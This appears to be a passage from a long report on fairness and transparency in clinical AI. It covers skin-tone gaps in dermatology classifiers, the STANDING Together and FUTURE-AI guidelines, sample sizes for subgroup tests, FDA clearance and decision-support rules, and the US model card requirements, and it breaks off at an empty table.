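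Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026), in *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, question whether skin tone is the main cause of gaps in accuracy. They tested four models by balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers averaged over the categories. A model trained on skin cancer scored 0.62 on familiar images and 0.21, not far above chance, on a collection dominated by eczema, infections and other conditions absent from its training data. On the DDI images, the four models' scores for the best and worst skin-tone groups differed by 0.10 to 0.18. Neither lighter nor darker skin consistently scored higher, and the cancer model did worst on the lightest skin.

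The drop in performance on unfamiliar diseases is convincing, but the finding on skin tone is weak. Each group had only 55 to 77 test images, so the three scores would differ by chance even if skin tone made no difference. Kunwor and colleagues acknowledge that the test was too small to support strong claims about the direction of any difference, and it doesn't show that the gap has gone. Their result does show that adding photographs of melanoma on dark skin will not by itself give a developer a tool that recognizes eczema on dark skin.

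The choice of test images can also hide poor performance. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* tested skin apps on 32 diagnoses, many of which look alike, and found an average sensitivity of 46.6%. The paper contrasts this with a 2024 study in which ChatGPT reached 81.2% accuracy on a set that had ten melanomas but no ordinary moles, which can be mistaken for melanomas.

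### STANDING Together: recording who is in the data

Two voluntary frameworks set out tasks based on these lessons. STANDING Together, the project behind the paper by Alderman and colleagues, consulted more than 350 people from 58 countries and produced 29 recommendations, 18 for people who create datasets and 11 for people who use them, such as developers.

Dataset creators should list the groups in the data, explain how they chose the categories, and name any group they know to be missing, with the reason. Some absences are harmless, such as the lack of adults in a collection of children's chest X-rays, but others suggest a problem, as when people with limited mobility are missing from a trial because they could not travel to the clinic that recruited for it. Before testing, developers should use published evidence and input from clinicians and patients to identify groups that might be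 at risk of harm. They should then report performance for each group, with its uncertainty, and look for performance gaps in groups they had not considered.

DeepDerm predates these recommendations, but it is a useful example of what they would require. The numbers in brackets refer to the recommendations.

| Recommendation | Applied to DeepDerm |
|---|---|
| Data origin and what patients knew (1.1d) | Describe all five sources, which include a public archive, two Stanford collections and images from the open web. State for each whether patients consented, or that nobody knows. |
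| Groups present and missing (1.2a) | State that most patients were White, and explain why others are scarce. |
| How the dataset records personal attributes (1.2b) | Disclose that the training images have no skin-type labels. If someone adds them, say who judged the skin type and how. |
| Groups at risk of worse health (1.2c) | Name patients with dark skin, whose skin cancer doctors tend to diagnose later. Publish only totals where details could identify someone. |
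| Labels at risk of bias (1.3f) | Separate the diagnoses that a biopsy confirmed from those that rest on a doctor's reading of the photograph. |
| Groups chosen in advance, with results for each (2.2a, 2.2d) | Report a sensitivity of 69% on light skin and 23% on dark skin, with the ranges around both. |
| Unexpected gaps (2.2e) | Compare results by age, sex and combinations of attributes as well. |
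| Plan to reduce the risk (2.4a) | State that the tool missed most cancers on dark skin, and set out how to limit, monitor and correct this. |

A developer who cannot meet an item should say so and explain why. Alderman and colleagues want a considered written answer to each item rather than a ticked box, and regard an honest account of a dataset's limits as a strength. This is sensible, because otherwise the developer who looks hardest for gaps would appear to have the worst data.

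### FUTURE-AI: from fairness to traceability

FUTURE-AI covers the whole life of a tool. Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues (2023), in *FUTURE-AI*, set out 30 recommendations agreed by 117 experts from 50 countries, and the *BMJ* published the guideline as *FUTURE-AI* (2025). The name comes from its six principles:

- Fairness: the tool performs equally well for different groups.
- Universality: it works outside the place where the developer built it.
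- Traceability: the developer and deployer document and monitor it throughout its life.
- Usability: people can use it safely and efficiently to reach a clinical goal.
- Robustness: it keeps its accuracy when cameras, operators or image quality vary.
- Explainability: it gives clinically meaningful information about the logic behind its output.

Fairness has three recommendations and traceability six.

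| Recommendation | Applied to DeepDerm |
|---|---|
| Fairness 1: define sources of bias | List them at the design stage. Skin color is the guideline's own example for skin cancer detection. |
| Fairness 2: collect attributes | Record skin tone, age, sex, clinic and camera, with consent and ethics approval. |
| Fairness 3: evaluate and correct | Compare sensitivity between groups, try a correction, check its effect on accuracy, and report any gap that remains. |
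| Traceability 1: manage risks | Enter "missed cancer on dark skin" in a risk file, with its likelihood, consequences and remedy. |
| Traceability 2: provide documents | Give patients and clinicians a leaflet, and hospitals and regulators a technical file. Both should disclose the gap. |
| Traceability 3: control quality | Detect unusable photographs and implausible results, and show how certain each result is. |
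| Traceability 4: audit and update | Repeat the test by skin tone at set intervals, such as every year. |
| Traceability 5: keep logs | Record the tool's predictions and the doctors' decisions, so that the hospital can trace a missed cancer. |
| Traceability 6: assign responsibility | Name who audits and maintains the tool, and who answers for its errors. |

The guideline by Lekadir and colleagues grades each item as "recommended" or "highly recommended", and its grades for fairness are not fully consistent. For a tool meant for patients, it highly recommends evaluating bias but only recommends collecting the attributes that the evaluation depends on. It also asks for bias detection only "when possible", meaning when those attributes are available. A developer who never recorded skin tone could therefore skip testing for bias by skin tone and still claim to have followed the highly recommended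 advice. STANDING Together is stricter because the developer would at least have to disclose and explain the omission.

### How many patients a test needs

Neither framework says how many patients from each group are enough, but a standard formula gives an answer. To estimate a sensitivity *p* to within a margin *d* at 95% confidence, the evaluator needs *n* patients with the disease:

**n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²**

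Estimating a sensitivity of 90% with a margin of 5 percentage points requires 3.8416 × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.0025, or about 139 cancers from the group, since only cancers count toward sensitivity. If the group supplies 5% of the cancers in a dataset, the dataset needs 139 / 0.05, or about 2,780 cancers.

| Expected sensitivity | Margin | Cancers needed in the group | Cancers needed in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
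| 90% | 5 points | 139 | 2,780 |
| 90% | 2.5 points | 554 | 11,080 |
| 70% | 5 points | 323 | 6,460 |
| 50% | 5 points | 385 | 7,700 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases, and measuring a tool that works poorly takes more cases than measuring one that works well. Comparing groups takes even more. With 139 cancers in each of two groups and a sensitivity of about 90% in both, the margin of error on the difference is about 7 points, so an evaluation could easily miss a real gap of 5 points.

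An evaluator can avoid most of this expense by oversampling, which here means collecting 139 cancers from each of two groups, or 278 in all. But this still requires enough patients with cancer in each group. Ten years of records from Stanford's clinics yielded 48 usable photographs of cancer on dark skin in the first DDI version. Frederickson, Adunyah and Wang (2026), in *Evaluation of GPT-5.2 for melanoma detection across skin tones*, drew equal samples of 92 lesions from each of five skin-tone classes. The design is fair, but even if all 92 lesions in a class had been cancers, there would have been fewer than 139. Hospitals would usually have to pool their patients' data to collect enough cases.

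### Justice, privacy and the choice of groups

The argument from justice is that patients left out of a dataset are less likely to benefit from tools built with it. This argument is especially strong in dermatology, because patients with dark skin are already diagnosed at a later stage and die more often as a result. FUTURE-AI's experts replaced a call for "diverse, heterogeneous data" with one for "representative data", but data that mirror the population can still be unfair to a small group. If a group accounts for 5% of cancers, a perfectly representative sample of 1,000 contains only 50 from that group, which is too few to test a tool properly. Justice to that group therefore requires oversampling, at least in the test data.

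Oversampling places a greater burden on the people it is meant to help. If a group with 5% of the cancers is to supply half of the test set, each of its patients is 19 times as likely as other patients to be asked for photographs and personal details. *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research*, a UK focus group study, notes that fears of commercial exploitation, re-identification and misuse make people less willing to share health data. Members of small groups are easier to re-identify because a rare combination of attributes can identify a person. Alderman and colleagues point out that in some countries a record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to prison or execution. Publishing only totals reduces the danger but prevents outsiders from checking results for combinations of attributes.

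Consent is the other difficulty. Lekadir and colleagues want informed consent to collect personal attributes, while Alderman and colleagues ask for an account of what patients knew and whether they agreed. Disclosing that patients were never asked is honest, but it does not make using their data ethical. Legal permission, such as the European Union's conditional permission to use sensitive data for bias testing, does not settle the ethical question either. A fair request would tell patients why their group is scarce in the data, who will profit, and whether the finished tool will be available where they get their care.

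Someone also has to decide which groups to compare. STANDING Together prescribes no fixed list, because caste, for example, may matter in one country and not in another, and it prefers self-reported categories. For skin tone, the Fitzpatrick scale describes how skin responds to ultraviolet light, and *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* notes that it was never meant as a general scale of skin tone. Researchers also divide the scale differently. Type IV is in the middle group in the DDI study but in the darker group in Tjiu and Lu, so the gaps they report between groups are not directly comparable. A developer could make a gap look smaller by merging categories, which is a good reason to set the categories before testing and to involve patients from the groups concerned.

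### Untested groups and synthetic images

A hospital may already own a classifier that nobody has tested on dark skin. The argument for not using it on patients with dark skin is that it could falsely reassure them. If DeepDerm performed in practice as it did on the DDI dataset, it would classify 77 of every 100 cancers on dark skin as benign, and some of those patients would not come back until the cancer had spread.

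Withholding an AI tool from a group of patients can also harm them. Daneshjou and colleagues cite an estimate that 3 billion people lack adequate care for skin disease, and for some of them the alternative to a mediocre tool is no examination at all. Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, found that AI and dermatologists performed about equally well across 11 prospective studies. They also found a high risk of bias in how the studies selected patients, so these results may not apply to everyone. A hospital that excludes a group will also never gather the evidence that could justify including that group.

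Whether a hospital should use the tool on an untested group depends on what happens after a "benign" result. If a doctor examines the lesion anyway, the tool can add a warning and does limited harm. If the result ends the inquiry, the hospital should use the tool on that group only in a supervised study. Developers can help by making the tool decline to classify images unlike those it was trained on. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* warns that a system may give a confident answer about such an image when deferring to a clinician would be safer.

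*Prioritizing human-AI collaboration in healthcare* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which AI support raised doctors' overall accuracy in remote dermatology but could widen the gap between skin tones. The overall figure does not show whether every group gained. If every group did, switching the tool off would hurt them all, so it is better to keep it and work on the gap. But if accuracy fell for one group, the tool harms those patients even though the average improved.

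Synthetic images, which a generative model produces, may have some use in training and might avoid the cost and privacy problems. But image generators have the same shortage of examples, and *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* cites evidence that they can underrepresent dark skin or produce images that are unreliable for diagnosis. STANDING Together requires dataset creators to disclose synthetic data and warns that such data can introduce bias. Synthetic images cannot replace images of real patients in a test, because no biopsy can confirm what a generated lesion is, and a high score would show only that the classifier's labels match the generator's.

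### Who pays and who checks

Under both frameworks, whoever builds the dataset or the tool bears the cost. Alderman and colleagues concede that small teams may struggle to find the time and money, and call on research funders to cover the expense. Laws and Cockburn (2025), in *Data Fit for Health Equity*, expect significant costs for health systems too, and report a lack of supporting tools such as documentation standards. A company has little commercial reason to pay for collecting data on 139 cancers from a small group of customers unless a buyer or a regulator requires it.

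Enforcement is also unsettled. STANDING Together lets funders and regulators decide whether to make its recommendations mandatory. Laws and Cockburn report that the UK and Australian device regulators and the UK's Medical Research Council have acknowledged the recommendations, but that these remain best-practice guidance. FUTURE-AI's experts considered third-party clinical evaluations but rejected them as impractical at scale, especially where resources are scarce. Developers therefore usually judge their own compliance, and outsiders often cannot check it because even the public summaries of FDA-cleared devices often omit patients' demographics.

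Neither framework sets a maximum acceptable gap in performance between groups. A developer could follow every recommendation, publish a sensitivity of 69% for one group and 23% for another, and still offer the tool for sale. The hospital would then have to decide whether to buy it and which patients to use it for.

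## AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration

Following STANDING Together and FUTURE-AI is voluntary, but the FDA can keep a medical device off the US market. Some clinical AI is not legally a medical device, and one condition for this exemption is that a practitioner can check the software's advice. The exemption therefore relies on practitioners to catch errors, and experiments suggest that they often miss them.

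### When software counts as a device

US law defines a device largely by its purpose, so software that a developer intends for diagnosing or treating disease is normally a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress excluded some decision support software, which advises practitioners about patients. The exclusion is in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) notes. The law firm analysis Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) lists four conditions, and the software has to meet all of them:

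1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from another measuring system.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives that person recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that he or she does not rely primarily on the software when deciding about an individual patient.

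The skin lesion classifiers fail the first condition because they analyze images, and an app that advises patients directly fails the third. A program that compares a patient's diagnosis and current drugs with a published guideline and shows the doctor the relevant passage could meet all four.

The fourth condition makes transparency a way out of regulation. To meet it, the FDA recommends that developers state the intended use, the patient population, the required inputs and, in plain language, how they developed and validated the algorithm, according to the law firm Frier Levitt. But if the software is not a device, the FDA does not review that information before sale, so the developer judges for itself whether it has disclosed enough. (A different federal office, ASTP, wrote the disclosure rule for software inside health records.)

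Note-writing tools are harder to classify. The FDA has indicated that some documentation software is administrative support and need not meet the four conditions, but Covington finds it unclear how the agency views the full range of these products.

### What changed in January 2026

On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on decision support. The statute did not change, and the agency still interprets it in largely the same way.

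The largest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA read the third condition as requiring a list of options, even where only one made medical sense. It now says it will not enforce the device rules against software that offers one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. An example is a program that suggests a particular approved drug based on a patient's symptoms and history. Because this is an enforcement choice and not a new reading of the law, the FDA could reverse it. The agency has not defined "clinically appropriate".

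The FDA may be similarly lenient toward software that turns a radiologist's written findings into a report summary with a proposed diagnosis. The software must not analyze the scan itself, and it must base its recommendation on what the agency calls "well-understood and accepted sources", such as clinical guidelines and peer-reviewed literature. Covington notes that the agency did not address tools that depend on proprietary algorithms or new kinds of data, which include much of machine learning.

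The FDA previously said that software for time-critical decisions fails the third condition. It now considers urgency mainly under the fourth, reasoning that a practitioner in a hurry may be unable to review the basis of the advice. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the FDA will also consider how automated the software is, and a little of the old wording remains. A sepsis alert is still likely to be a device because staff must act on it within hours.

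The Commissioner presented the revision as a way to promote innovation in AI, but Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance does not specifically mention AI. They also call it unusual for the FDA to make such changes without first asking for public comment. A day later, the agency withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). Developers therefore have no clear answer on whether a model that nobody can fully explain could ever satisfy the fourth condition.

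### Whether practitioners catch the errors

The best-known test of this is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023), a randomized experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant reviewed written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were. Some cases came with predictions from a reasonably accurate AI model and others with predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model always gave a high probability of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older.

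Half of the participants also saw an explanation that highlighted the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Highlighting in irrelevant places could have alerted them to the bias.

| AI advice | Change in accuracy without explanation | Change in accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Without AI, the participants were right 73% of the time. The biased model lowered their accuracy much more than the standard model raised it. Explanations recovered only about two percentage points of that loss, which could be due to chance.

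Newer experiments have had similar results. In *Care to Explain?*, Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with simulated AI advice. One group saw the relevant area highlighted and the other saw a similar image from an earlier patient. When the advice was correct, physicians were right in 92.8% of cases with highlighting and 85.3% with comparison images. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 23.6% and 26.1%. Some of these cases would have been difficult without AI too, so over-reliance does not account for the whole drop. Still, highlighting helped more than comparison images only when the advice was correct.

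Training may not solve the problem either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All could consult ChatGPT's advice on six written cases, along with conventional sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the other half.

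None of these experiments involved real patients. A doctor on a ward can examine the patient again or order another test, and real tools may be wrong less often than those in the experiments. But a doctor on a ward is also interrupted, tired and short of time. The first two studies used image software, which counts as a device no matter how it explains its output. The trial in Pakistan tested something closer to the software that Congress excluded, and the doctors still did worse even though they could read the advice and compare it with other sources.

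These results weaken the assumption behind the fourth condition, which requires only that a practitioner be able to review the advice. Even a careful practitioner, who sees one patient at a time, cannot notice that a tool does worse for one group. Someone else has to count the tool's errors across many patients, and for a regulated device the obvious time to do so is before sale.

### Clearance by comparison

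Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process. The developer names a device already legally on the market, called the predicate, and argues that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to it. The two must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness, and the developer must supply data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

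The FDA confirms in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) that an AI device can be equivalent to a predicate without AI if it meets these tests. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that about a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) descend from devices without AI.

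There are two other main routes. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo review, in which the developer must show that the device is safe and effective without relying on a predicate. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires the most evidence. The route also matters in lawsuits. Of the 691 AI devices that Lin and colleagues studied, 668 came through 510(k), 20 through De Novo and three through premarket approval.

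Comparing a new device with an earlier one, called a predicate, saves work when the two are closely alike and the predicate has good evidence behind it. The danger is that a series of devices could each be cleared by comparison with the one before, even though nobody thoroughly tested the first. A 510(k) application can include clinical data, but the amount varies. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, a review of public records, found a formal clinical trial reported for 8.6% of devices and an analysis of existing patient data for 68.6%. The other 22.8% had no reported clinical testing and relied on their similarity to a predicate.

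### What the FDA requires and what it recommends

The FDA's most detailed text on transparency and bias in AI devices is a draft guidance published on January 7, 2025. It is not binding, and the agency's page for the document marks it "Not for implementation". The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the second-tier list. The agency moved it to the top tier on October 1, 2026, and planned to publish it within 12 months, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The guidance was therefore still a draft nearly two years after its publication.

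Finalizing the draft guidance would not make it law. The FDA states in the draft that "should" in its guidance means a recommendation, and that developers may use another approach if it satisfies the statute and regulations. Some binding rules already apply to AI devices, but they are much more general than the draft.

| Subject | Binding rule | Recommendation in the 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Information for users | Labeling must let a licensed practitioner use a prescription device safely and for its intended purpose. | State that the device uses AI, and describe its inputs, output, training data, test results and known limits. A model card is optional. |
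| Subgroup evaluation | The general labeling rules name no patient groups. Rules for a particular type of device may require more. | Report performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, site and equipment, with confidence intervals. |
| Monitoring | The manufacturer must report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused or contributed to. | Give users tools and instructions for monitoring performance where safe use depends on it. |

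The draft includes specific recommendations that would have helped in the earlier cases. Developers should disclose how they determined the correct answer in the training and test data, which might expose a poor label. They should also report results for each alert threshold a hospital can choose, by subgroup where applicable. Even the definition of "sex" needs care, because a hospital may record what patients report while the developer used sex at birth.

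Special controls, which are rules for particular types of device, can make subgroup evaluation a legal duty. The controls for software that helps radiologists diagnose suspected cancers, in 21 CFR 892.2060, require test data with enough cases from "important cohorts" to estimate performance in each. The rule's examples of cohorts include other illnesses and the way the image was acquired, but not race, sex or age. The FDA continues to add special controls, and on November 30, 2026 it published orders for two more kinds of software, including one that analyzes images from swallowed capsule cameras, according to The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026). The controls for the capsule software cover risks such as algorithm failure and false positives.

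A change to a device that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application, which discourages developers from improving a model. They can instead submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how they will test them. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that once the FDA has authorized the plan with the device, the developer can make those changes without a new application for each. The developer of a skin classifier could use such a plan to retrain it on more images of dark skin and set a minimum sensitivity that the new version must reach for each group. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final, unlike the 2025 draft, but both are guidance.

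### What the public summaries disclose

When the FDA authorizes a device, it publishes a summary of the evidence. Hospitals often have little other information, except from the seller, about how the device performs in different patients. Lin and colleagues read the summaries for all 691 AI devices that the FDA had listed up to July 2023. Only 31 summaries (4.5%) described the demographic makeup of the patients in the study, and 60 (8.7%) reported performance separately for any subgroup.

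| Performance reported by | Devices | Share of all 691 |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 49 | 7.1% |
| Age | 37 | 5.4% |
| Race or ethnicity | 17 | 2.5% |
| Skin tone | 1 | 0.1% |

The share of devices with a publicly reported subgroup result rose from 2.5% among those cleared before 2021 to 19.3% among those cleared from 2021 to mid-2023. These data predate the 2025 draft, so they cannot show whether it has changed reporting. A missing result also does not prove that nobody did the test, since the developer may have given the result to the FDA confidentially. That may satisfy the FDA, but it does not give hospitals the result.

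Reports of harm are sparse too. Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse events, including 30 injuries and one death, linked to 36 of the devices. Some of the harm came from hardware, such as scanners loud enough to damage hearing. The low number is weak evidence that diagnostic software is safe, because when software misses a tumor, the scan looks normal to the doctor and the FDA may never learn of the error.

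### Three devices with patient outcomes

An accurate AI device does not necessarily help patients live longer or suffer less. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, a review by Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) in *PLOS Digital Health*, looked for evidence of such benefits. It covered every AI device that the FDA had authorized up to December 5, 2025. The researchers ran an automated search of the medical literature for device names combined with outcomes such as death and readmission. They also collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages and looked for results and publications from those trials.

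Thirty-four devices (2.5%) were linked to trials registered in advance. Of these devices, 12 had posted results, 12 had a peer-reviewed publication, and three had a trial whose main outcome matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of all the devices studied and three of the 34 trials. Nine trials reported subgroup analyses: five by sex, four by age and three by race or ethnicity (some reported more than one).

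The review's title overstates what this method can establish. The researchers counted only what they could link to a device, and a summary written at clearance is unlikely to mention a trial that began afterward. The 12 publications come only from registered trials. Lin and colleagues searched more broadly and found peer-reviewed research on 272 of the 691 devices they studied. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed unregistered and unpublished studies, and that without a comparison group they cannot tell whether other medical devices do any better. They describe the 34 trials as prospective, but their table classifies four as retrospective.

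Even if the true number of devices with data on patient outcomes were ten times as high, it would be about 2% of the total. Not every device needs a trial that measures patient outcomes. Software that measures the volume of an organ, for example, may only need to be accurate. The lack of outcome data matters most for tools that change who gets treated, because a tool can find more disease without making anyone healthier.

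Abulibdeh and colleagues propose evidence in three stages. Before clearance, developers would test on diverse stored data and report demographics. Around the time of clearance, they would study at least 500 patients in real clinical work. Afterwards, they would run a trial at several hospitals with at least 2,000 patients and subgroup analyses planned in advance. These samples are small for comparing groups. If 10% of 2,000 patients have the condition and a minority group accounts for 5% of those cases, the trial would include ten cases from that group, far too few to estimate sensitivity for it. The trial would need to oversample the group, or the developer would have to measure accuracy by group in a separate dataset, which is cheaper.

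### The case for lighter review

Some developers complain that the FDA already asks for too much. In October 2025 the Australian company Harrison.ai petitioned the agency to exempt some radiology software that detects, diagnoses or triages disease. A company with at least one cleared product of this kind could have launched similar ones without a new 510(k) application, but would have taken on extra duties on monitoring, transparency and training. Harrison.ai called the existing process "burdensome and ill-suited to the rapidly evolving nature of AI", according to Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices*. In *Closing the AI innovation gap*, the company argues that it aimed to get more comprehensive diagnostic support to doctors, not to reduce safeguards.

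This argument has some merit. Delaying a product that works harms patients, and review before sale has produced little public evidence. Software also changes quickly. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who want stricter rules, concede that a version may be obsolete by the time its trial ends. Monitoring products in use could reveal problems that a test on stored images would miss.

The FDA denied the petition in April 2026 (Serebrov, 2026, *FDA says no to partial 510(k) exemption for some AI devices*). It refused to treat the different types of software as interchangeable, and said that a past clearance may not show that a company is proficient even in the processes behind the cleared product (Carey, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). It suggested that change control plans could achieve some of the same aims. The American College of Radiology had asked the FDA to attach conditions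 to any exemption, including narrower eligibility, qualified users and more transparency before and after sale (AuntMinnie, *ACR sends FDA a wish list for AI device 510(k) exemption petition*).

The FDA was right to refuse, because monitoring detects a fault only after patients have been exposed to it, and does so slowly when the fault affects a small group. A developer that tests on pooled data before launch can find in weeks a fault that one hospital's monitoring might not detect for years.

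In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to assess the risks of generative AI devices and monitor them after sale, in a discussion paper announced by FDA (2026). The paper proposes judging a device by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong output would be. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supports that approach in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) but warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay useful products and drive away investment. The agency received more than 500 comments, which RAPS's *GenAI* describes as offering varied advice. It plans to draft guidance on generative AI by the end of September 2027.

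Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, wants Congress to write specific rules for models that academic medical centers develop and use, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He argues that the law should regulate these models, but not as commercial devices. These centers have the patient records needed for a subgroup evaluation, but no outside buyer to ask for the results.

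## The US model card rule and its repeal

FDA review covers only software that counts as a medical device. From January 2025, a second federal rule required companies that supplied predictive tools inside electronic health records to disclose how they had developed and tested the tools, whether or not the tools were medical devices. The rule came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department and for a time called ASTP. Mondaq's *HHS Proposes Rule to Deregulate Health IT and Advance AI Interoperability*, a law firm's analysis, describes the requirements as narrow but among the few federal transparency safeguards for AI in health care. ONC repealed the requirements in October 2026, effective December 28.

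### Why a voluntary program binds most hospitals

ONC runs a certification program for health record software. A vendor that wants certification submits its product to an ONC-authorized body, which checks it against a list of 60 criteria, including login security and reporting to cancer registries. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an article for investors, explains that each criterion requires the vendor to build a feature, have it tested, document it and keep it current through every new release.

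No law requires vendors to seek certification. But Medicare, the public insurance program that mainly serves people over 65, adjusts payments to hospitals and doctors according to how they use health records, and they need certified software to take part in these payment adjustments. ASTP/ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2025) reports that 96% of hospitals and 78% of physicians had a certified record system in 2021, so a vendor without certification would have very few hospitals to sell to.

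Vendors could not easily skip the decision support criterion, because ONC made it part of the "Base EHR" definition, the core set of functions on which the Medicare programs rely. Vendors had to meet the criterion by the end of 2024 to remain certified to that definition.

All of these duties fell on the vendor. A hospital had to buy certified software, but it had no obligation to read or act on what the vendor disclosed.

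### Which tools the rule covered

The disclosure duty was part of a larger rule, "Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability" (HTI-1), which ONC (2024) published in January 2024. The health department (HHS, 2023) had announced the rule a month earlier and described its transparency requirements as the first of their kind. Their stated aim was to give clinical users a consistent set of basic information to judge whether an algorithm was fair, valid, effective and safe.

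The rule applied to what ONC calls predictive decision support interventions. *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Mintz, 2024) describes these as software that supports decisions using relationships derived from training data. Their output may be a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. A sepsis alert fits the definition, but a reminder written directly from a clinical guideline doesn't, because it isn't derived from training data. ONC called such reminders "evidence-based" and required fewer disclosures for them, including the guideline's citation.

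Vendors had to supply information only about predictive tools that they provided as part of their own certified products, and they were free to provide no such tools. For a tool that a hospital built itself or bought from another company, the record software only had to offer fields in which the hospital could enter the information. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, a guide to hospital AI governance, states that hospitals owed the same disclosures for their own tools, but the regulation did not require this. The rule still had a wide reach because most US hospitals with predictive AI use models from their record vendor.

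### The 31 source attributes

HTI-1 called the required facts "source attributes". ONC later called them the "AI model card" requirements, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). The regulation, reproduced in ONC's *Decision support interventions*, arranges them in nine groups. For some attributes, the vendor could state that the information was not available.

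| Group | What the vendor had to describe | Attributes | Could be "not available" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details and output | Who developed the tool and who paid, what the output value means, and what type of output it is | 4 | 0 |
| Purpose | Intended use, patients, users and role in the decision | 4 | 0 |
| Cautions | Uses to avoid, known risks and limits | 2 | 0 |
| Training data | Who was included and excluded, use of traits such as race and sex as inputs, how representative the data are, and how relevant to the intended setting | 4 | 0 |
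| Fairness in development | Steps to make the output fair and to reduce bias | 2 | 0 |
| External validation | Where, how and by whom the tool was tested on other data, and on which patients | 4 | 4 |
| Performance | Validity and fairness in internal and in external test data, and studies of patient outcomes | 5 | 3 |
| Upkeep | How the developer monitors validity and fairness, and results in local data | 4 | 2 |
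| Updates | How often the developer updates the tool and corrects its performance | 2 | 2 |
| Total | | 31 | 11 |

Most of the 11 optional attributes concern evidence from outside the developer's own data. A vendor that had never tested its tool on another hospital's patients could therefore comply in full, but it had to say that it had no such evidence, which is useful for a buyer to know.

If the duty had applied to Optum's cost-based risk score, the first group would have required the company to describe the output as predicted spending, and a hospital looking for its sickest patients might have noticed the mismatch before buying.

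The fairness attributes were weaker. HTI-1 did not define fairness, name a measure or set a minimum, so a vendor could choose whichever comparison made its tool look best. Vendors had to describe how well their training data represented patients by race, language, sex and other traits, but the rule required this "at a minimum" only for traits the tool used as inputs. Optum's score did not use race, so a vendor of a similar product could have argued that it did not have to describe the racial makeup of its training data.

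Hospital staff could also edit the attributes and add new ones. A hospital that had run its own test could record the result beside the vendor's figures.

### The duty to manage risk

Beyond disclosure, HTI-1 required vendors to analyze, and take steps to reduce, each predictive tool's risks in eight areas: validity, reliability, robustness, fairness, intelligibility, safety, security and privacy. Vendors also needed policies on how they acquired, managed and used data. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that they had to disclose their risk management publicly. They also had to keep both their risk management and the source attributes up to date.

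This was closer to a safety duty than a labeling rule, but like STANDING Together and FUTURE-AI, it set no maximum gap between groups. A vendor could therefore adopt a modest remedy, record the remaining gap on the card and keep its certification.

### A card for an invented readmission score

Many hospitals try to prevent patients from having to return soon after they go home. The card below describes a fictional tool that estimates each patient's risk of returning, so that nurses can call the patients most likely to need help.

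| Group | Entry |
|---|---|
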